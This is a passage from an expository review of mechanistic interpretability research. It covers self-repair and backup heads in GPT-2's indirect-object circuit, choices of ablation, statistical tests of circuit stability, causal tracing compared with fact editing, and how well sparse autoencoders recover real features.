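Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, although they had seemed to be mainly responsible for producing the answer. Other heads now had large direct effects, and Wang and colleagues labelled eight of them backup name movers. They chose the eight from heads that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class, and they call this cut-off arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resembled the original name movers. One of the negative name movers, 10.7, also began to push the output towards the right name.

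This resembles the redundancy that geneticists find in yeast, but it arose differently. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from *dropout*, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one layer of attention heads at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and later MLPs that normally lowered the logit of the model's top answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

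McGrath and colleagues therefore distinguish a layer's *direct effect*, with everything else held fixed, from its *total effect*, which includes the response of later layers. The activation patching score measures the total effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later layers have compensated for the other 0.3.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this for individual heads in several models on ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed *self-repair*, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. So a head's average self-repair is a poor guide to what will happen on any one prompt.

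Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup part. Before computing the logits, the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges whatever remains. If it enlarges everything by 2%, a logit of 15 gains 0.3, which offsets most of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

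They also found that the backup heads move names on other kinds of text even when nothing has been removed. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on Wang and colleagues' prompts, and researchers who used a different population of prompts might have called them name movers.

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair does limited damage to a search for circuits, because the search only has to identify the important heads. A few heads matter far more than the rest, and they usually stand out even if ablation understates their effects. That seems right for heads such as 9.9, but the argument is less reassuring for heads near the cut-off, or for a set of prompts on which the repair is nearly complete, as it was when the name movers were removed.

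### What to put in a head's place

Removing a head means replacing its output with something else, and the choice of replacement can change how important the head seems. Suppose a head outputs 2, 2, 3 and 9 on four prompts, and the model's score falls by 1 for each unit of difference between the replacement and the original output.

| Type of ablation | Replacement | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
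| Zero | 0 | 4.00 |
| Resampled | The output from a randomly chosen prompt | 2.75 |
| Mean | 4 | 2.50 |
| Optimal | The constant that does least harm (anything from 2 to 3) | 2.00 |

The head seems twice as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation. The extra damage comes from giving later parts of the model a value that the head never produces.

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they used mean ablation instead. They calculated the means over prompts with three different names to remove the information that a name was repeated. One name occurs twice in every ordinary prompt for this task, so an average over those prompts would still carry that information.

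Zero ablation can even reverse the sign of an effect. Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer of a small model, where only the final rescaling could change in response. On some tokens, this raised the logit of the right answer even though the head had been adding to it, because the rescaling increased the rest of the logit by more than the head had added.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a common scale. They pair each prompt with one that has the opposite answer. If a component's activation is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

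λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

The dose is 1 if the component keeps its normal activation, −1 if it takes the activation from the opposite prompt, and 0 at the midpoint. If a component's normal and opposite activations are 4 and −2, setting it to zero is a dose of −1/3. If they are 6 and 2, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well past the activation from the opposite prompt. Zeroing is therefore a very different intervention for the two components. Mean ablation has a similar problem. It puts name mover 9.6 outside its natural range on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9.

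Ahmad and colleagues used this scale to re-examine the backup heads. They gradually changed the dose to name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured how ten later heads responded. Seven of the ten changed along nearly straight lines, contributing more to the right answer as the name movers' signal weakened. A head that switched on only after the name movers failed would have shown no change at first and then a jump. Head 10.7, the negative name mover, had by far the steepest line. In the intact model, it suppresses the name that the name movers promote, so it has less to suppress when their signal weakens.

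Self-repair therefore looks more like a weakening of suppression than an emergency response. The evidence comes from one small circuit, and Ahmad and colleagues checked their lines at doses between those used to fit them, so other smooth curves might fit as well. Still, a gradual response explains why head 10.7 changed so much when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers.

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

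Researchers can also patch in either direction. They can *corrupt* a clean run by giving one component its activation from a prompt that lacks the answer, or *restore* a corrupted run by giving one component its activation from the clean prompt. The two directions find different components. The lamp with two switches illustrates this if both switches are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one.

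| Wiring | Turn A off in the clean run | Turn A on in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp needs A or B | Stays lit: no effect | Lights up: full effect |
| Lamp needs A and B | Goes dark: full effect | Stays dark: no effect |

Corrupting a part tests whether the behaviour needs it, while restoring a part tests whether it is enough on its own. Suppose a lamp lights when either of two switches is on, and both are on. Corrupting one switch at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though the lamp depends entirely on the pair.

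Wang and colleagues corrupted clean runs, so they didn't detect the backup heads until they removed the name movers together. Restoring clean activations in corrupted runs would have missed other heads. A name mover needs both a signal that steers its attention away from the repeated name and the name "Mary" to copy. If researchers restored only the S-inhibition heads in a run about Anna, Paul and Tom, the name movers might attend to the right position, but the wrong name would be there.

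Philosophers have long called the first difficulty *overdetermination*. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that most methods for finding circuits count something as a cause only if the effect would have been different without it. When two causes are each sufficient, removing either one alone doesn't change the effect, so these methods systematically miss both. Averaging over more prompts doesn't help if the redundancy is present in all of them.

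Mueller's second warning is that a cause's effect may not carry through a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a head may strongly affect a later head that matters to the answer, yet have no effect on the answer itself. Wang and colleagues judged even the connections between early heads by their effect on the final logit difference, so they could have missed heads of this kind.

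Measuring effects on an intermediate component can reveal some of the components missing from a circuit. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists included a component that recognised sequences, but no earlier components feeding into it. Mueller measured effects on that component's activation instead of on the model's answer, and found earlier components that responded to particular numbers and to lists of numbers. Doing this for every component would produce a circuit too large to understand, so researchers have to decide how much of the causal chain to include in their explanation.

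### Statistical tests of six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) devised three strict tests for a good circuit and applied them to six published circuits. They treated a circuit as a set of connections between components, whereas Wang and colleagues chose heads.

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to score higher.
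- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt has no relation to how well the full model does.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing a connection that the researchers added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that programmers wrote by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
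| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a description of computer code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Identifying the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Giving a year later than a stated one | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the test found no violation, so a circuit can pass more easily when the test uses fewer prompts. The hand-written circuits were a useful check that the tests don't reject everything.

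The failures of the indirect object circuit vary in seriousness. The first adds little, because we would not expect a circuit with 87% of the model's average logit difference to beat the model half the time. The second is more informative because it means that the rest of the model still carries information about the task, as the backup heads had already suggested. The third is compatible with the earlier minimality result, because Wang and colleagues could choose which other heads to remove first and tested whole heads, which can be useful even if some of their connections are not needed.

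Shi and colleagues also concluded that the published circuits were far from random selections of parts. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections barely changed how well the circuit approximated the model. These circuits therefore include parts that matter, but their boundaries are not very precise.

### The same task in other models

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many attention heads are enough to carry an answer from one prompt to another. They took two prompts with different answers, copied the outputs of a set of heads at the last token from the first prompt's run into the second's, and checked whether the model switched to the first prompt's answer. They counted a set as sufficient if the model switched more than 90% of the time. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small on 2,048 pairs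 of prompts.

The smallest sufficient set had three heads. The other 23 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit could still be necessary, because copying the answer at the last step skips the steps that find it. Two heads were enough in each of five other models with the same design, trained from different random starting points. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate.

Ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, varied more. The smallest set that He and colleagues found had one head in two runs, two heads in four, three heads in three and five heads in one. The number of heads could also change while a model's performance stayed steady. During one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, but the share of prompts on which the best single head could carry the answer fell from 93% to 29%.

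The size of a circuit also depends on the threshold researchers choose. If the best two heads succeed 89.9% of the time, the circuit needs a third head at a threshold of 90% but not at 89%. He and colleagues found that estimates from 100 prompts are often wrong about whether a set of heads meets such a threshold.

Where the redundancy lies also differs between models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares six models on this task by removing a small group of directions at the second mention of the subject, at the end of the prompt, or at both. In five models, performance stayed well above chance after either removal alone and fell to about chance after both. In GPT-2 small, removing the directions at the second mention alone was enough to reduce performance to about chance. A researcher who knew only GPT-2 small could mistake this dependence on the second mention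 for a general fact about the task.

Wang and colleagues' account of what the main heads do has held up much better than the claim that their 26 heads make up the complete circuit. Nothing in the later work overturns the evidence that the name movers copy names or that position signals steer them. Ahmad and colleagues found, from the weights alone, that later heads respond most to the name movers when the name movers' output aligns with the weights that determine where those heads attend. This link is plausible because the function of these heads involves attending to the right name. Hu and colleagues also cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the heads that carried it out changed.

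Even the algorithm isn't the only one that works. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and two heads on a stripped-down version of the task with six names and no other words. It answered perfectly. One head mainly added the two names together, and the other mainly added the right name and subtracted the wrong one:

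(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary.

John cancels out without a chain of heads that finds the repeated name and directs a name mover's attention away from it. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because those models learn many tasks at once. The small model never had to process real sentences, so we can't conclude from it that GPT-2 has more heads than it needs.

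## Two tests of average-effect scores: resampled data and model editing

Wang and colleagues chose the heads in their GPT-2 circuit by their average effect on one set of prompts. If such averages reflect something stable about a model, a similar set of prompts should produce much the same circuit. If they also show which components produce a behavior, they should help researchers change that behavior. Researchers have tested both expectations, with disappointing results.

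### A circuit as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit much as a pollster treats a survey result. Each connection between two components has an activation patching score S on each prompt. What researchers want to know is its mean over all the prompts they could have used,

μ = E[S(x, x′)],

where x is a prompt and x′ is the altered prompt that supplies the replacement activation. They can only average over a sample, and they then apply some rule, such as a cut-off, to decide which connections to keep. The circuit therefore depends on the sample and the rule as well as on the model.

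Exact scores are expensive. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and measuring each one takes two runs of the model per prompt, so 1,000 prompts would require about 65 million runs. *Edge attribution patching* is a much cheaper approximation. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output score changes when an activation changes very slightly:

estimated effect = gradient × (replacement activation − original activation).

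For example, if the output score is the square of an activation, and patching changes that activation from 3 to 1, the exact effect is 1 − 9 = −8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 × (1 − 3) = −12. This overstates the effect because the gradient shrinks as the activation falls. *Integrated gradients* refines the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. At 3, 2 and 1 the gradients are 6, 4 and 2, which average 4, so the estimate becomes 4 × (1 − 3) = −8. In a real network, the refined estimate is usually still approximate.

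Méloux and colleagues found that a connection's exact score in GPT-2 small varies widely from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. For the simple gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

An average can be precise even when the individual scores vary this much. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts give an average with a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a small error can matter near a cut-off. If two connections have true means of 1.00 and 0.98 and the cut-off is 0.99, a 5% error can easily put the wrong one in the circuit.

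### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux and colleagues tested how much this matters by looking for circuits in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, one trained to follow instructions. The tasks were identifying the indirect object, giving a year later than a stated one, and making a verb agree with a singular or plural noun.

Their main test was the *bootstrap*. They drew prompts at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing it, until they had a new set of the same size. Some prompts therefore appear several times, and about 37% of the originals don't appear at all. They did this 100 times, each time using integrated gradients to search for a circuit. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases of the old ones.

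They compared circuits by *Jaccard overlap*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If one circuit contains connections a, b, c and d, and another contains b, c, d and e, the circuits share three of the five connections, so the overlap is 0.6. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

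| How the prompts changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

For two circuits with 20 connections each, an overlap of 0.56 means they share about 14, and 0.79 means they share about 18.

The rows aren't fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb prompts. Excluding that task, the averages from their detailed results are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. The gap between the first two is puzzling, since a new set of prompts is also a random sample. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections vary with the sample while the general mechanism is more stable. But on the indirect object task, the circuit error in the basic Llama model was 66% with the bootstrap and 15% with new prompts, so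 the two tests may have differed in more than how the prompts were drawn.

The results also varied widely between models and tasks, which the averages don't show. In GPT-2 small, the bootstrap circuits for indirect objects had an overlap of 0.67 and an error of 11%. In the two Llama models, the overlaps were 0.39 and 0.34, and the circuits disagreed with the full model on about two-thirds of prompts. Circuits that reproduce so little of a model's behaviour are poor evidence about whether its mechanism is stable.

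Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their detailed bootstrap results, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes. Its overlap is 1.00, but the circuit usually consists of a single connection.

### Changing the settings

Researchers also choose how to estimate the scores, whether to combine them by sum or median, and what to use as a replacement activation. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these settings on the same data and compared each circuit with the median one. In the instruction-trained Llama model, the median circuit for the year task had 28 connections, and another combination produced a circuit with 10. The two circuits shared 3 of their 35 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.086, but their errors were almost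 the same, at 19% and 20%. On the indirect object task, two circuits shared only 1 connection out of 14, although neither matched the model well.

These choices don't produce random circuits, however. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small by varying many settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of the circuits, and one connection, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92% of them. The researchers acknowledge that an overlap measure that gave more weight to important connections might show that the circuits share a stable core and differ mainly in their less important connections.

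They list other limits too. They calculated exact scores only for GPT-2 small on two tasks, and found all their circuits with edge attribution patching and its variants. Their three tasks follow simple rules, so the results may differ for open-ended writing. Unstable estimates also don't prove that no single circuit is correct, since better approximations or more data might remove some of the instability.

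Other researchers are building stability into the search itself. *CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often each connection appears across a range of settings and labels it core, contingent or noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit will stay the same if the dataset changes by no more than a stated amount. Both methods can identify a dependable core, but a connection left out of that core may still be important for a few kinds of prompt.

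### Noise or context

An exact patching score is the same every time if the prompt and the replacement are fixed. Variation in exact scores between prompts therefore reflects real differences between cases rather than noise, and the question is whether those differences follow a pattern.

Removing a head might lower the logit difference by 1 whenever Mary's name comes first in the prompt and by 3 whenever John's does. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the mean drop would be 2 and the standard deviation would be 1. The standard deviation would then be half the mean, about what Méloux and colleagues found, but here name order predicts every score exactly.

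Several checks could separate the possibilities:

- **More prompts.** Going from 100 prompts to 10,000 makes the standard error ten times smaller. If circuits from different samples then agree, the earlier ones disagreed because the samples were too small. The scores on individual prompts will vary as much as before.
- **Exact scores.** Comparing exact and estimated scores on the same prompts shows how much of the variation comes from the gradient approximation.
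- **Groups chosen in advance.** If name order matters, scores should be similar within each group and differ between groups, including on new prompts. Choosing the groups afterwards is much weaker evidence, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing the prompts will find one that seems to work.
- **Changing the context.** Swapping the names in a single prompt should move the score from 1 to 3. If an earlier component carries the information about name order, patching that component alone should move it too.

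The last check is the best evidence of a mechanism because it shows what the head's effect depends on. If the effect reversed sign between contexts, researchers might need to describe the head together with that earlier component, much as Sober and Lewontin wanted to describe the sickle-cell allele together with the allele it is paired with.

Redundancy can also make circuits unstable while the mechanism stays the same. If connections A and B do the same job, and the selection rule keeps whichever scores higher, half the bootstrap circuits might contain A and the other half B. A researcher could detect this by checking which connections replace each other and removing both from the model. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes clustered around several separate values, which would fit this explanation, but a few connections close to the cut-off could produce the same pattern.

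### Stable circuits can still be wrong

A method that returned the same ten connections for every model would have a perfect overlap, so researchers also need to test whether a circuit is any good. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, score a circuit by the share of the model's performance that it recovers:

(circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated).

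If the logit difference is 4.5 for the full model, 3.0 for the circuit and 0.5 with every component ablated, the circuit recovers 2.5/4, or 62.5%. The benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary cut-off. It calculates two scores, one for high performance and one for closeness to the full model. Leaving out GPT-2's negative name movers could improve the first score and worsen the second.

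The benchmark covers four tasks and five models, including one trained to contain a known circuit. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to switch off did best at finding circuits. In a second part of the benchmark, which tests features, the dictionary elements of sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. Except in the model with a known circuit, the circuit scores measure behaviour, so the two Llama circuits for the year task could receive similar scores even though they barely overlap.

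Researchers can also check whether their method finds the same kind of thing in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, if researchers tested 144 attention heads that had no effect, they would expect about seven to pass a 5% significance test by chance.

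The paper tests BERT, a language model, with random weights. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier trained on those activations also did better than chance. Random weights still turn different words into different numbers, so a classifier can use differences in wording even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

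Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and accepting a finding only if it is stronger than what those copies produce. When they tried this with classifiers, it removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. They consider this test a very weak requirement. More broadly, they propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against other plausible explanations.

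The random-weights test means something different for patching scores. Changing a head in a random network does change the output, so a large score there can be a valid measurement of that effect. It shows only that a large score is weak evidence of a learned mechanism.

A more specific comparison can be more useful. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) changed one stored fact at a time in a small Gemma model and looked for features that became active as a result. At first, 94% of the features in their graph of the edited model counted as newly active. Only 14% remained when they required each feature's change to be larger than 99% of the changes on prompts about unedited facts.

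### Tracing a fact

Editing facts provides the second test of average effects. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find out where a model keeps facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching that restores parts of a corrupted run:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations. It should answer "Seattle".
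2. Run it again after adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its value from the first run. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that activation's *indirect effect*.

Meng and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations in layer 15 at the last token of the subject (such as "Needle") recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers carries the information to the end of the prompt.

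They tested this by editing an MLP's weights, using a method they called ROME. It treats one table of weights, W, as a memory that turns an input k, representing the subject, into an output v, representing what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes W so that k now produces v*. In its simplest form, such a change is

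new W = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying the new W by k gives v*, while any input at right angles to k gives the same output as before. ROME adjusts this formula to limit changes to the outputs for the inputs that the model receives most often. On a test of 10,000 facts, 99.8% of its edits produced the new answer.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there before the edit, even though the success seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

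### Does tracing predict where edits work?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing with editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already completed correctly. ROME and a related method had edited GPT-J successfully within layers 4 to 9, but for many facts tracing pointed to other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

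Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine layers and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95. They then tested how well they could predict the scores from the choice of layer, the tracing effect for that fact at that layer, or both.

| Used to predict the edit's score | Share of variance explained |
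|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

If edits worked best where the fact was stored, a larger tracing effect would go with a higher score. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

The choice of layer probably explains 94.7% of the variance mainly because edits fail at the last layer. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. Tracing also had little to predict because nearly every edit succeeded. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. This left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

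Tracing helped most with a task that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble it, but it added only about 3 points. In this task, an edit had to make the model give the right answer even when noise had corrupted the subject.

They concluded that the two methods test different things. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model runs, while editing depends on where a change can override that information. An edit can therefore work far from where tracing finds the information.

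Tracing is still useful. As Hase and colleagues point out, it helped to reveal the importance of MLPs at the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The average over 1,000 facts was useful for finding a good general place for edits, but it was a poor guide to the best layer for any particular fact, just as the average effect of smoking isn't enough to establish what caused Harry's heart attack.

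### Edits at random heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an even clearer case, using a 7-billion-parameter model and questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Earlier researchers had picked 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads because a classifier could use their activations to tell true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to the output of those heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that the same edit worked much less well on 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the chosen heads were special.

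They then trained the best intervention they could find for each set of heads. These interventions worked about as well as fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model, whether the heads were the chosen ones or random ones. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five worked as well as the full set, and none of those five was among the heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. The chosen heads had looked special because the original intervention was far from the best available. A successful edit therefore shows that a location can control the behaviour, which is much weaker than showing that the model normally uses that location to produce it.

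### Editing the lookup instead of the answer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied to Hase and colleagues that the problem is how researchers choose where to edit. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, so it favours components that format a fact as an answer. If an edit changes only those components, the model may still hold the old fact and express it in another way.

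Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLPs that retrieve the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained classifiers on each layer's activations and chose the layers where the sport suddenly became easier to predict. For more varied facts, they first found the components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, and then the MLPs that most affected the answer through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared the results with those from fine-tuning parts chosen by tracing.

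The differences were clearest when Guo and colleagues tested the edits in new ways. They taught the models new sports for some athletes, then asked multiple-choice questions about those athletes. Models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than with any other choice of what to edit. Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the old sports of half these athletes and asked about the other half. As much as 63% of the old knowledge returned after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

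These results favour choosing components by their role, at least when the aim is to remove a fact rather than change an answer. The evidence is limited because the relearning test was informative for only one of the tasks. When the edit changed the sport of every athlete who played, say, basketball, most ways of choosing what to edit did about equally well. The evidence about roles was also partly statistical, since it came from classifier accuracy and average effects along particular paths. The improvement came from measuring something closer to a component's supposed role.

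### Trying an edit first

More recent work has mostly supported Hase and colleagues' practical advice to choose the layer by testing edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with diffusion models, which fill in hidden words over several rounds. In both kinds, tracing and editing pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject. The best layers to edit overlapped with those found by tracing but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by measuring how well edits worked.

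In some models, causal effects can still be a good guide to which layers to train. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained AI agents on human corrections, in one version changing only the layers that causal tests had identified. That version beat ordinary training in all three runs with a Qwen model but failed in other model families. Two rules for predicting where it would work also failed, including one based on how deep in the network the causal effect peaked.

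The effect of a weak edit may predict the effect of a stronger one better than measurements of where the model represents the information. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what would happen when they pushed a model's activations along a chosen direction, including whether this would damage related knowledge. The location measurements added little, but the effect of a push at strength 0.1 was much more informative about pushes at 0.25 and 0.5. In three models, predictions that included the weak push's effect ranked a case where a given outcome occurred above one where it didn't about 80–83% of the time.

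## Features learned from activations, and whether the model uses them

The last two sections covered heads, MLPs and connections, which engineers build into a model. Each can do several unrelated jobs, so many researchers train a second network on recorded activations to find patterns that may be finer parts of the model. People in the field often call these patterns "features". Showing that the model computes with them takes further evidence.

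### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most of this work rests on the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where x is a layer's list of activations for one token, each f is a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any one token. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a set of directions, called its *dictionary*, from many examples of x. It works in two steps:

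1. The *encoder* turns x into a list of strengths, z = ReLU(Ex + b), where E is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which switches those features off.
2. The *decoder* rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Dz + c. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and c is another list of constants.

Training adjusts both steps to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

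average of [‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)].

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, so a larger λ generally gives fewer active features and a larger reconstruction error. Some designs instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, with activations of 3 and 4. An autoencoder could rebuild these from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), at strengths 3 and 4, with a penalty of λ times the total strength, or 7λ. The single direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5 rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the single direction, but only if activations like these are common enough to justify a dictionary entry. A direction that lowers the loss by 1 on 10% of tokens lowers the average loss by 0.1, while one that lowers it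 by 5 on 1% of tokens lowers the average by only 0.05.

Later layers play no part in training the autoencoder. Researchers could record the activations, delete the model and still train it the same way. A learned feature is therefore a pattern in a dataset. It isn't yet a statistical unit like Fisher's average effect, because nobody has changed the feature and measured what happens.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right parts. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. When every direction was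 equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9%, but another explained 67% of the variance and closely matched only 3 of the 3,200.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In a January 2025 blog post, Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a more general version of this worry. They distinguished *features of the activations*, which describe the statistical structure of a layer's activations, from *features of the model*, which the model's own computations use. Roughly, the first kind gives the shortest description of the activations, and the second gives the simplest causal graph of the whole model. They argued that methods that study one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find the first kind.

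One of their examples is a curve through a ten-dimensional activation space. An autoencoder with 500 directions can approximate the curve by dividing it into 500 tiny segments, with only a few directions active at any point. Later layers might instead read the curve through 100 directions that follow it closely in a few crucial places and loosely elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of segment features like this in GPT-2 small, where the curve encodes each token's position in the text.

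The two dictionaries could differ greatly. Suppose the curve covers 1,000 positions and the autoencoder divides it evenly into segments of two positions. A model that mostly uses information about the beginning of a text might have 50 directions for the first 50 positions and another 50 for the remaining 950, or 19 positions each. The autoencoder's segments would then be twice as long as the model's at the start and about a tenth as long everywhere else. The autoencoder could still reconstruct the curve very accurately, so finding the model's own division would require examining how later layers use the curve.

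Activations can also contain structure that the model never uses. If two inputs always fall on a complicated curve in the training data, the activations will reflect that curve even if the model processes the inputs independently. Other structure is a by-product of the model's calculations. For example, ten neurons might together approximate x². The next layer might read only the one direction that carries the answer, and the activations don't show which direction that is.

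A different problem is that the sparsity penalty favours whichever features give the fewest active at once, regardless of how the model's later layers read the activations. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two features active for each object, or "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", with only one active. The penalty favours the combinations. If three colours and three shapes could all be active at once, it would favour separate features, since there would be six of those and nine combinations.

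One of several objections from readers of the post was that researchers can test a feature by changing it during a run and checking whether the output changes as expected. This test can expose structure that the model ignores, but it's less useful for telling a true feature from a direction close to it, because changing either will affect the output. The best direction for reading a feature may also differ from the best one for changing it.

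Another reader tried the x² example and found that one of the directions in which the activations varied most was fairly close to x², though it didn't help explain the network. Someone else pointed out that the same analysis finds the right direction when applied to gradients of the output instead of activations. This supports the original argument, since the gradients contain information about what the next layer uses.

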